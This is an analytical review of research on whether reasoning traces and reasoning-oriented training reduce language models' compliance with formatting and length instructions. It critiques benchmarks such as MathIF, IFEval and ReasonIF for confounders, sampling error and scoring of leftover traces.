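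To test whether lower attention to the constraint tokens causes failures, an experiment would have to change only the attention. A researcher could raise the attention weights on those tokens while the model writes its answer, keep the reasoning trace word for word the same, and count how many failures become passes. Li and colleagues report only a correlation, which supports roughly their claim that lower attention is "predictive" of failure. In their abstract, they go further and describe reasoning as diverting attention.

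### Longer traces and harder problems

Fu and colleagues argue that if a reasoning trace reduces compliance by drawing attention away from the prompt, longer traces should reduce it more. Using MathIF, their mathematics benchmark, they sorted each model's responses into six bins by trace length and plotted compliance for Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In all three models, hard and soft accuracy fell as the traces got longer. They suggest that a long trace puts more distance between the constraint and the final answer, so the model is more likely to overlook the constraint.

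Problem difficulty could produce the same decline even if distance had no effect. A model writes more when it is stuck, and the benchmark's results show that it also complies less on hard problems. These are the three models' hard accuracies by problem source. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and AIME contains competition problems.

| Source | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
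|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.3 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| Minerva | 52.2 | 34.4 | 20.0 |
| MATH-500 | 40.0 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| Olympiad | 26.7 | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| AIME | 18.3 | 13.3 | 15.0 |

Difficulty alone could produce a steep decline in compliance as traces get longer, even if trace length had no effect. Suppose Qwen3-32B wrote its longest traces for AIME problems, its next longest for Olympiad problems and its shortest for GSM8K. If the 420 responses were split by trace length into six bins of 70, the bin with the shortest traces would contain only GSM8K problems and have a hard accuracy of about 73%. The bin with the longest would contain all 60 AIME problems and ten Olympiad problems, with a hard accuracy of about 20%. Real trace lengths won't separate the datasets this neatly, but difficulty is still, in the terms of the previous section, a confounder of trace length and compliance.

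The number of constraints could work in the same way. Qwen3-32B has a hard accuracy of 61.4% on prompts with one constraint and 35.0% on those with two or three. If extra constraints also lengthen the model's reasoning, prompts with several constraints will be concentrated in the long bins. This can't explain the decline in soft accuracy, though, because soft accuracy is higher with three constraints (69.5%) than with two (57.5%). Responses that reach the limit of 16,384 tokens also fall in the longest bin, and they may have no finished answer to check.

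All three models in the plot comply much less often when the source problems are harder. OlympicCoder-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which are also in the benchmark, would have made a better test because their compliance isn't lower on harder sources. OlympicCoder-32B has a hard accuracy of 36.7% on GSM8K and 38.3% on AIME, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B has 15.6% and 18.3%. If these two models' compliance declined across the length bins, the decline would be harder to attribute to problem difficulty.

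### Changing the trace on purpose

In addition to the binned analysis, Fu and colleagues ran three intervention experiments. Each compares conditions on the same prompts, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results. Other factors may still have changed along with the intervention, and these have to be considered separately for each experiment.

The simplest test forced the model to keep reasoning. Whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B tried to end its trace, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as the number of these interruptions rose from two to eight. This is the most direct evidence that extra reasoning can lower compliance. But the model wouldn't have produced this reasoning by itself, and the reasoning followed a word that usually signals a mistake. By the eighth "Wait", a model that had solved the problem correctly might well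 reconsider everything, including the format. The test also used a single small model on the 90 GSM8K problems, where it presumably had the least need for more reasoning. An independent measurement on 90 prompts can have a margin of error of up to 10 points either way, although rerunning the same prompts should make comparisons between different numbers of interruptions more precise.

The second experiment changed the length of the traces through training. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer and capping responses at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Responses over the cap earned nothing, which encouraged shorter responses. The last column below is the average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

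| Cap in training | Hard accuracy | Prompts passed (of 420) | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 72 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1k tokens | 19.05 | 80 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2k tokens | 16.43 | 69 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4k tokens | 16.91 | 71 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8k tokens | 14.29 | 60 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Soft accuracy falls consistently as the cap rises, but hard accuracy does not, although Fu and colleagues write that both "consistently decline." Hard accuracy rises slightly between 2k and 4k, and three of the five rows are within three prompts of each other.

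The sampling error is large enough to matter here. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 420 prompts, the margin of error is plus or minus 3.6 points for a rate of 17% and 4.8 points for a rate of 50%. The largest difference in the hard-accuracy column is 4.8 points, between the 1k and 8k caps. The margin of error on that difference is about 5.0 points for two independent samples, so the difference is just short of statistically significant.

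Both models answered the same prompts, so the samples aren't independent, and the 20-prompt difference could still be significant. It would be if no more than about 100 prompts had passed under one cap and failed under the other, but the totals alone don't show how many did. The margin of error also leaves out variation between training runs, since a second run with the same cap would produce a somewhat different model.

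Even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to trace length, because the cap also determines which problems the model can learn from. With 1,000 tokens, the model will rarely finish a hard problem, so it will rarely earn a reward for one, and its mathematics score drops by more than seven points. The 1k model therefore differs from the 8k model in which problems it learned from as well as in how much it writes. Fu and colleagues separately compared several ways of training a reasoning model from a base model, and that comparison has the same problem on a larger scale.

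### Repeating the constraint after the trace

If distance between the constraint and the answer is the problem, putting the constraint next to the answer should solve it. In the third experiment, Fu and colleagues let the model finish its trace, added "Wait", and then repeated the constraint before the model wrote its answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29% (184 to 249 prompts). This gain of 15.5 points is well outside the sampling margin of about 6.7 points.

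The model also solved fewer problems: correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%, which is close to the limit of what sampling error could produce. The trade-off was worse for the smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 4.5 points of hard accuracy, which is within the margin of error, but lost 9.3 points of correctness, which is outside it. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one point of soft accuracy, while its correctness fell from 51.90% to 30.00%. Fu and colleagues call the loss modest, which is fair for Qwen3-32B but clearly not for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B.

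What the Qwen result isolates is the effect of a reminder. The trace got longer, if only by "Wait" and the repeated constraint, and compliance went up, so the sheer amount of text before the answer can't be the whole problem. But a reminder does more than shorten a distance. It states the constraint twice, which adds emphasis, and it interrupts the model at the moment when it would otherwise have started its answer. Two more conditions would help to tell these apart:

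| Condition | Constraint near the answer | Constraint stated twice | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | no | no | no |
| Constraint stated twice in the prompt | no | yes | no |
| "Wait" alone after the trace | no | no | yes |
| "Wait" and the constraint after the trace | yes | yes | yes |

Fu and colleagues tested the conditions in the first and last rows. The second row would test how much effect emphasis has without proximity. The third row resembles their forcing experiment, in which "Wait" seemed to do harm, so the interruption probably isn't what helped. However, that experiment used the small model, not Qwen3-32B.

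When models are compared, a low score after reasoning may not mean that the model is unable to satisfy the constraint. At least 65 of the prompts that Qwen3-32B failed were within its ability, since it passed them when given a reminder. A developer whose prompt format happens to restate the constraints late will get a higher score from the same weights than one whose format doesn't.

### The evidence against a link with length

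Li and colleagues looked for the same connection between trace length and compliance but concluded that length has no meaningful link with how well a model follows instructions. For each prompt, they subtracted the score without reasoning from the score with it, then correlated the difference with the length of the trace. A correlation of −1 would mean that the benefit of reasoning falls in a perfectly linear way as length increases, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Across 13 models, the correlations ranged from −0.176 to 0.153 on IFEval and from −0.053 to 0.143 on ComplexBench.

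The correlations are indeed small. A correlation of −0.176 means that length accounts for about 3% of the variation. But with 541 prompts, a correlation beyond about 0.084 in either direction is unlikely to be chance, and four models exceed that on IFEval. Mixtral-8x7B (0.132) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.153), both ordinary models prompted to reason, have positive correlations. The other two models have negative correlations, −0.176 and −0.161, and are the only ones in the table trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Fu and colleagues also studied reasoning models, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Length might matter a little for models trained to write long traces and not for models prompted to write short ones. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only two such trained models, and their correlations on ComplexBench are just 0.033 and −0.053.

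The prompted traces may also have been too short to reveal a problem. Those in Li and colleagues' case studies run from a paragraph to about a page, whereas Fu and colleagues allowed more than 16,000 tokens. Results from traces of a few hundred tokens can't rule out harm to compliance at 10,000.

Subtracting the score without reasoning controls for difficulty better than the length bins do, since hard prompts tend to lower both scores, but it doesn't remove the effect of difficulty completely. If the model fails a prompt without reasoning, its score can only stay the same or rise with reasoning, and if it passes, its score can only stay the same or fall. If hard prompts lead to long traces, scores will therefore have more room to rise on prompts with long traces and more room to fall on those with short ones. This pushes the correlation between trace length and score change upward and could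 hide a real drop in compliance caused by longer reasoning.

Self-reflection is also evidence against a simple distance effect. It puts the original trace, the first answer and a new reflection between the instruction and the final answer, so the distance is greater than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Most models still did better on IFEval, but 10 of 14 did worse on ComplexBench. How the model uses the additional text seems to matter more than its length, and when the constraints are short and checkable, going back over them is a good use of it.

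### Long and short traces for the same question

Sampling several responses to the same question lets researchers study natural variation in reasoning length while holding difficulty fixed. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested whether models answer less accurately when they reason for longer. In one set-up, they sampled five responses to each question, with no instruction about length, and ranked them from the shortest reasoning trace to the longest. They then calculated the accuracy at each rank across all questions.

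Let $y_{q,k}$ be 1 if the response with the $k$-th shortest trace for question $q$ is correct, and 0 if it isn't. With $Q$ questions, the difference in accuracy between the longest and the shortest traces is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(y_{q,5} - y_{q,1}\right)$$

Every term compares two responses to the same question. Each question appears exactly once in each rank, so the group of longest traces contains the same mix of easy and hard questions as the group of shortest ones. Suppose a model writes 400 to 600 tokens on an easy question and gets it right 70% of the time, and writes 6,000 to 9,000 on a hard one and gets it right 20% of the time. Sorting all the responses by length, as Fu and colleagues did, shows accuracy falling from 70% to 20% as length increases, while ranking them within each question shows no difference.

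Gema and colleagues did find a difference on several tasks. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, reads irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest traces to 30% for its longest. Claude Opus 4, the strongest of the three Anthropic models in the study, fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%.

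Difficulty can't explain these drops, but differences between attempts at the same question still can. A model that makes an early mistake may run into contradictions, start again and write a great deal before giving a wrong answer, so the trace is long because the attempt is failing. Gema and colleagues saw signs of this when they read the shortest and longest traces for a set of logic puzzles, in which the model has to work out from a list of clues who sits where and likes what. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, they tested one hypothesis after another and second-guessed their own deductions. The extra reasoning may have led the models astray, or they may have reasoned for longer because they had already gone wrong.

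Their other set-up helps to decide between the two explanations. They told the models how much to reason, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget, and compared accuracy across budgets. The tester sets the budget before the attempt begins, so a bad start can't influence it. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the fruit questions fell in this set-up too, so additional reasoning probably does harm it there. DeepSeek-R1's collapse from 70% to 30% didn't reappear, as one would expect if its long traces were mainly a sign that it was struggling with the question.

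On the logic puzzles too, the decline was stronger and more consistent when the models set their own length. Gema and colleagues offer a different reason, which is that an explicit budget may make a model more careful to stay on task. The budget request is an additional instruction, so it has the same drawback as the chain-of-thought prompt. It also controls length only loosely, since different models wrote very different amounts for the same request.

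These results don't transfer directly to instruction-following. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out the harm from longer reasoning, and found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. They also measured whether the answer was right. The constraints in their puzzles are clues to a solution, not rules about the form of the response, and a model can lose track of a clue without becoming more likely to use a comma when told not to.

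The design would transfer easily, however. Fu and colleagues already sampled responses with some randomness, so running each MathIF prompt five times would yield traces of different lengths for the same problem and constraints. If the shortest and longest traces had different outcomes on a fifth of the 420 prompts, the margin of error on the difference in hard accuracy would be a little over four points, small enough to detect an effect close to the size of the decline across the length bins. A small or absent difference would be harder to interpret, because lengths vary less within a problem than between problems. If all five traces for a word problem are between 300 and 500 tokens long, comparing them can't show what would happen at 8,000.

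## Differences that come from training rather than from reasoning

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 seem well suited to measuring how reasoning affects instruction-following because the same company made both, they share an architecture, and only R1 writes a reasoning trace. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025), a study of dialogue summarization, treats them as a fair comparison for these reasons. Li and colleagues tested the pair on their two benchmarks. V3 scored 85.2 and R1 scored 83.3 on IFEval, and they scored 71.2 and 71.1 on ComplexBench.

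But R1 and V3 differ in more than the reasoning trace. DeepSeek trained them separately from the same base model, V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on curated examples to make its output readable, fine-tuned it again on a mixture of reasoning and non-reasoning data, and then used reinforcement learning. Models trained separately can differ in the examples they see, the behavior that earns a reward, the order of the training stages, and how much practice they get with requests like "use no commas". Any of these differences could change an IFEval score, which is why Li and colleagues attached their caveat to such pairs.

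In the notation used earlier, R1's reasoning-oriented training is the property under study. The gap between R1 and V3 is the sum of a training term, $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$, and a trace term, $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$. The two published scores give only the sum, which is −1.9 points on IFEval, or about ten prompts. Li and colleagues also report that V3 scores 84.3 when prompted to reason, almost exactly halfway between the other two scores. Each half of the gap is only about five prompts, which is weak evidence for attributing half to reasoning and half to training. On ComplexBench, the prompted V3 and R1 both score 71.1, so there is almost no gap to divide.

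Results for later versions of the two models are inconclusive. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) scores the March 2025 version of V3 at 67.5 on its instruction-following test and the May version of R1 at 64.9, with uncertainties of 3.0 and 2.5 points respectively. R1 again scores lower, but the difference could be noise.

A gap between reasoning models and chat models is easy to attribute to the wrong cause. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which studied emotional support rather than instruction-following, originally concluded that reasoning made models worse at "warm restraint", after three reasoning models scored about two points below comparable chat models. It retracted the claim when 11 comparisons that switched reasoning on and off within a single model showed no effect. This result indicates that the reasoning trace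 didn't cause the gap, but differences in training could still explain it, because switching reasoning on or off doesn't change a model's training.

### What happens to an instruction-tuned model

Some reasoning models have a known parent that was already good at following instructions. Fu and colleagues compared three such models with their parents, and *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) compared four. One model appears in both studies, so the table's seven rows cover six reasoning models. Each was made by training its parent further to reason. The scores are prompt-level accuracy on IFEval.

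| Parent | Reasoning model | Tested by | Parent's score | Reasoning model's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Fu and colleagues | 90.4 | 78.7 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Zhao and colleagues | 89.8 | 76.9 | −12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | Fu and colleagues | 81.0 | 58.0 | −22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B | Zhao and colleagues | 77.3 | 54.2 | −23.1 |
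| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | Zhao and colleagues | 77.3 | 37.3 | −39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | Fu and colleagues | 80.0 | 57.1 | −22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker-7B | Zhao and colleagues | 67.8 | 34.2 | −33.6 |

These losses are far too large to be sampling error. Fu and colleagues also found drops of 8.7 to 12.6 points on FollowBench, where a language model judges whether the answer meets the constraints, so the losses aren't specific to IFEval's checks.

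OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B have the same parent model and the same number of parameters, and both reason before answering, yet they score 17 points apart. The presence of a reasoning trace can't explain that gap. The differences on MathIF are even wider. Qwen3-32B has a hard accuracy of 43.8%, s1-32B has 21.0%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning on a base model, has 15.5%. Fu and colleagues ran all three with the same token limit and sampling settings.

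One plausible explanation is that the new training overwrites the old. A model that has learned to follow word limits may stop doing so after training on thousands of long mathematical solutions, because that training doesn't reward it for following them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Zhao and colleagues suggest preventing it with more varied data or with methods that discourage large changes to the weights. The table can't confirm this explanation, because the reasoning models also wrote traces during the test, so each loss combines the training term and the trace term.

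### Teaching base models to reason

Fu and colleagues trained some models themselves, so the recipe for those is known. They started from four Qwen2.5 base models and about 40,000 mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, they had QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, solve the problems, and kept the 18,000 correct solutions with traces of at most 8,192 tokens. They trained some models only to imitate these solutions, some by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and some by reinforcement learning alone. The reinforcement learning rewarded each correct answer. In a variant of the recipe without imitation, a model also received a small bonus of 0.1 for putting the markers around its trace. The table shows hard accuracy on MathIF.

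| Base model | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | Reinforcement only | Reinforcement with format bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

Qwen2.5-7B shows the clearest damage. Fine-tuning cut the number of prompts it passed from 67 to 33 out of 420, a drop of 8.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.4. Reinforcement learning alone lowered its score by 5.5 points, just outside the margin. Both kinds of training improved its mathematics as intended, raising its average on five benchmarks from 13.6 to 23.1 with fine-tuning and to 28.4 with reinforcement learning.

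The other three models never lost more than 2.2 points, or nine prompts, and none of those losses is significant by itself. Fu and colleagues call the drop "slight but consistent", and every run without the format bonus ended below its starting point. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all runs from the same base model share one "before" score. If the base model scored high by chance on that test, every model trained from it will seem to have declined.

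The low starting scores limit what these runs can show. The worst of the 23 public models that Fu and colleagues tested on MathIF has a hard accuracy of 7.6%. A model can reach a score like that partly by accident, such as by happening to avoid a forbidden word. Three of the four base models started at 10% or less, so even a training recipe that removed all their ability to follow instructions might have lowered their scores by only two or three points. Qwen2.5-7B started higher and fell nearly to that level.

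A base model also hasn't had the instruction tuning that later training might erase, so these experiments give little evidence about why a model like s1-32B does so much worse than its parent. A more useful experiment would start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and include a control trained on the same 18,000 problems with short solutions and no reasoning traces. Without that control, we can't tell whether the harm comes from learning to reason or just from training on a lot of mathematics.

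### One teacher, two sets of answers

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of training on reasoning traces while keeping the questions and the teacher model the same. The teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered each question once with reasoning switched off and once with it on. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 base models in five sizes, one group on the plain answers and another on the traces and answers together. They ran the experiment with 1.3 million general-purpose examples and again with 300,000 mathematical ones.

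Their 18 benchmarks included IFEval, but their main results table averages its score with those from SQuAD and CoQA, two tests in which the model answers questions about a passage. These are the averages.

| Student | General data, plain | General data, reasoning | Change | Math data, plain | Math data, reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24.9 | 41.3 | +16.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | −23.6 |
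| 1.5B | 37.0 | 60.5 | +23.5 | 50.8 | 38.3 | −12.5 |
| 3B | 52.2 | 64.7 | +12.5 | 59.8 | 48.6 | −11.2 |
| 7B | 56.4 | 70.4 | +14.0 | 66.5 | 60.4 | −6.1 |
| 14B | 66.1 | 74.2 | +8.1 | 70.8 | 69.2 | −1.6 |

Learning to reason helped every student that trained on general data and hurt every student that trained on mathematics. Students that learned from plain mathematical answers did fine, so the harm appears only when the reasoning format and mathematical data are combined. Boizard and colleagues conclude that the format caused the harm and the mathematics didn't, but the format can't explain the harm by itself, because it helped students that trained on general data. The interaction is large. At 3B, the effect of learning to reason differs by almost 24 points between the two kinds of data.

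This result fits the pairs above rather well. Developers often teach models to reason mainly with mathematics and code, and in this experiment the mathematical traces caused the loss. The loss also shrank steadily as the student models got bigger, which may be one reason the 70-billion-parameter model lost less than the smaller ones. But different developers trained those models in different ways, so size is only one possible explanation.

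It is unclear how much of this reflects instruction-following. The 7B student's average loss of 6.1 points could come from an 18-point loss on IFEval and none on the two reading tests, or from no loss on IFEval and about nine points on each reading test. The plain columns suggest that the reading tests contribute to the differences. Students trained on plain mathematical answers beat those trained on plain general answers by 5 to 14 points at every size, although the tests involve no mathematics. This is probably because both reading tests include an instruction to put only the answer in a box, as do the mathematical training examples. If so, the averages partly measure practice with that formatting instruction.

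Three language models, rather than the benchmark's own programs, scored IFEval by voting on whether each answer met its constraints. They saw only the end of the output because many outputs were long. A judge that sees only the end can check a required closing phrase, but it can't count the words in a long essay or rule out a comma in the first paragraph. The judges agreed closely with one another on average across the benchmarks, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right when all three were missing the same text.

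The format of the training examples is the main variable in Boizard and colleagues' experiment, though not the only one, as they describe it. The teacher's final answers also differ between modes. In one printed example, the plain answer to a question about a Canadian lottery is two sentences long, while the answer after reasoning adds several details about earlier lotteries. The reasoning examples are also 5 to 20 times as long, and the researchers chose a higher learning rate for them. Most importantly here, the students that learned to reason also reasoned when tested, so although the design keeps the questions and the teacher constant, it doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of reasoning during the test.

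Another of their experiments comes closer. They trained students on mixtures of reasoning examples and plain ones in various proportions. When reasoning examples made up 25% to 50% of the mixture, students kept giving short answers but did substantially better at mathematics than students trained only on plain examples. Learning from traces had changed the answers even though the students weren't writing long traces themselves. Above 50%, the students switched to reasoning by default. So whether a model reasons at all may depend on a proportion that its developer chose for other purposes, in which case the trace mediates the effect of training.

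### Keeping a reasoning model from reasoning

The direct way to separate the effects of training from those of the trace is to stop a reasoning-trained model from producing a trace. Zhao and colleagues did this with a method they call Zero-Thinking, which inserts the end-of-trace marker immediately after the user's request so that the model has to answer directly. This supplies the missing score, $Y(1,0)$. If the trace caused the whole loss on IFEval, removing it should bring the model back to its parent's score.

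| Model | Parent | Full trace | Zero-Thinking | Training: $Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$ | Trace: $Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 67.8 | 32.7 | 33.3 | −34.6 | −0.6 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 77.3 | 54.2 | 37.3 | −39.9 | +16.8 |
| s1.1-32B | 77.3 | 37.3 | 42.3 | −34.9 | −5.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.8 | 75.6 | 63.2 | −26.6 | +12.4 |

None of the four models gets anywhere near its parent. Two of them do considerably worse without the trace, which means that reasoning was making up for part of the damage. For OpenThinker-32B, the plain comparison with its parent shows a loss of 23 points, but the training term is a loss of 40. Only s1.1-32B gains noticeably from not reasoning, and even there the trace accounts for just 5 of the 40 points. (The full-trace scores for OpenThinker-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B are each more than a point lower here than in the study's main results.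 The difference is too small to matter for this argument.)

This is the best evidence so far that the big gaps come from training, but it is less clear what the training did. A model that has always written a trace before answering may do badly without one because the situation is unfamiliar. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic subjects, suggest this. R1-Distill-Llama-70B gets 71.6 with its trace, slightly better than its parent's 70.5, but only 41.2 under Zero-Thinking. Training presumably made the model depend on the trace rather than erasing much of its knowledge of chemistry and law, since it can still answer the questions when allowed to reason.

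Some of the 26.6-point loss on IFEval probably has the same explanation. That part of the loss is still an effect of training, and anyone who plans to run the model this way should expect it, but it doesn't measure how much of the parent's ability to follow instructions has disappeared. Turning reasoning off doesn't undo the training that went into it, even in a model with an official switch, such as Claude. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that Claude with thinking off "is not the same thing as its base model".

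Zhao and colleagues also tried shortening the trace instead of removing it. In Summary-Thinking, GPT-4o condenses the model's own trace, and the model answers from the condensed version. On IFEval this raised s1.1-32B from 37.3 to 54.2 and QwQ-32B from 75.6 to 77.3, but it lowered the other three models by four to seven points. Zhao and colleagues write that summaries "consistently" improve helpfulness, which isn't true of instruction-following.

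With a GPT-4o summary, s1.1-32B's MMLU-Pro score rises from 43.8 to 69.6, slightly above its parent's 67.1, but its IFEval score remains 23 points below its parent's. A well-organized trace apparently lets the model use its knowledge fully but doesn't restore its compliance, as one would expect if the training had specifically weakened instruction-following. Alternatively, the summaries may help more with multiple-choice questions, because a summary can state the answer, while the model still has to write a compliant essay by itself.

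Less-Thinking cut off each reasoning trace after 10%, 20%, 50%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its length. In its plotted results for s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B, the full trace was generally not the best choice, though the best cut-off varied between benchmarks. Chance would produce the same pattern, because if length made no difference, the full trace would be one of seven equally good options and another would come out ahead six times out of seven. Showing that a particular cut-off helps would require choosing it on one set of prompts and testing it on another.

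QwQ-32B is missing from the table above because Zhao and colleagues list no parent for it. *Reasoning or Not?* pairs it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In that comparison, QwQ with its full trace is only 1.7 points behind on IFEval, while s1.1-32B is 39.9 points behind. But if QwQ has a different parent, the 1.7-point gap doesn't measure the effect of its training.

### Training that might close the gap

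The results for QwQ and R1 suggest that a reasoning model can follow instructions about as well as a comparable ordinary one. R1's developers included non-reasoning data in its fine-tuning, which may have preserved skills that training only on mathematical traces would have eroded. R1 is also about ten times the size of the largest model in the tables above, and its size could instead explain why it lost so little of its ability to follow instructions.

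Fu and colleagues tried more deliberately to repair the damage, using a format bonus. Reinforcement learning had lowered Qwen2.5-7B's hard accuracy by 5.5 points, and the bonus recovered 4.0 of them, raising it from 10.5% to 14.5%. That is 17 more prompts, slightly less than the margin of error for two independent samples. The smaller general model also improved by about a point, and the two mathematical models didn't improve.

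The bonus rewards only the markers around the reasoning trace, so it isn't obvious why it should help with following instructions. Perhaps a model that separates its reasoning cleanly from its answer is less likely to mix the two. But the 7B model with the bonus also learned less mathematics, averaging 24.8 compared with 28.4 without it, so it may have kept more of its original compliance simply because the training changed it less.

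A stronger test would reward the model during training for each constraint it meets as well as for the correct answer, which is feasible because a program can easily check MathIF's constraints. The evaluation should use types of constraint that were absent from the training, since models tend to overfit to familiar ones. If a model trained this way matched its instruction-tuned parent, learning to reason need not reduce compliance.

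If the model trained with reasoning traces outperformed its parent, that would not by itself show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the new model would also have trained on thousands of extra instruction-following exercises. A fair comparison would train the parent on the same exercises with the same rewards, but without the traces.

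## Differences created by the way the test is run

Even if a developer runs both models with reasoning on and off, the gaps between the four scores can mislead if the scoring program reads the reasoning trace as part of the answer, a model runs out of tokens, or the sampling settings suit only one mode. The scores with reasoning off are also hard to interpret if a model still reasons in its answer.

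### Scoring the trace by mistake

An example prompt in Inspect Evals' *IFEval* (part of a public collection of ready-made tests) asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page about a medieval count. The summary must have at least 300 words, contain no commas and highlight at least three sections. Suppose a model writes a 150-word reasoning trace that begins "The user wants a summary, at least 300 words, with no commas", then a summary of only 260 words, with no commas and three highlighted sections.

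| Constraint | Trace left in | Trace removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 300 words | pass | fail |
| No commas | fail | pass |
| Three highlighted sections | pass | pass |
| Constraints met | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Leaving the trace in gives the wrong result on two of the three constraints, but the errors cancel out in the total. If the summary had 320 words, it would meet every constraint, and leaving the trace in would turn a pass into a failure.

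A reasoning trace left in the response can wrongly raise or lower the score, depending on the constraint. It can break a word limit, a capitalization rule, or a requirement to wrap everything in JSON or repeat the request first. It can also help the response meet a minimum length or keyword count. It doesn't affect a required closing phrase, because the trace comes first. Loose scoring rarely fixes the problem, since it deletes at most the first and last lines and most traces are longer than that.

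The amount of extra text can be large. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, part of the manual for its testing software, includes an example log entry with a reasoning trace of 1,905 words and an answer of 85. A scorer that counted both would fail the answer on any word limit below 1,990. The trace had evidently arrived in a separate field here, because the answer has 85 words both before and after the clean-up step. Other models return the trace and the answer in one block of text, with markers around the trace, and the tester has to separate them.

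Many researchers run their tests with EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a free program that sends a benchmark's prompts to a model and scores the output. In the notes for an August 2025 release of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) announced an option that strips the trace before scoring. The tester specifies the marker that the model uses to close its trace. The option works with three common programs for running open models, and according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), it was still available in May 2026.

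Because the tester has to supply the marker, a run without it may score the trace along with the answer. Scores from older versions of the harness may have the same flaw, unless the testers removed the traces in some other way. Part of the answer can be lost even when the marker is correct. Alibaba's Qwen team published sample code with Qwen3-8B that treats everything up to the last closing marker as the trace. If the model writes the marker again halfway through its answer, the code discards the first half of the answer.

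### Scoring the trace on purpose

Some users may want to control the trace itself, for example to read it in their own language or to keep its cost down. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow instructions about the trace, pairing each of 300 questions from mathematics, science and common-sense tests with one such instruction. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how a model would score if it ignored the instruction and reasoned in English as usual.

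| Instruction for the trace | Items | Score if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Use only a given language | 52 | 27% |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | up to about 20% |
| End with a given disclaimer | 49 | 0% |
| Wrap the reasoning in JSON | 47 | 0% |
| Use only capital letters | 43 | 0% |
| Use no commas | 56 | about 0% |

The 27% comes from the 14 of 52 language items that ask for English. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at the 20th percentile of the trace lengths that the model GPT-OSS-120B produced without any instruction. GPT-OSS-120B would therefore meet the limit about a fifth of the time without trying, and models with longer traces would meet it less often.

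Six open reasoning models each took the test in two versions. In one, the instruction applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, the model had to explain its reasoning in the main response, and the instruction applied to that explanation. Average compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the response. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, scored 25.0% in the trace and 78.7% in the response. No model ever complied with an instruction to reason in JSON or in capitals.

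A model with traces as short as GPT-OSS-120B's would score about 8% even if it ignored every instruction, so up to half of the 15.6% may not reflect any control over the trace. This also suggests how much a leftover trace could lower a model's IFEval score. If models don't reason in capitals when the prompt explicitly asks them to, they are very unlikely to do so when the rule applies only to the response.

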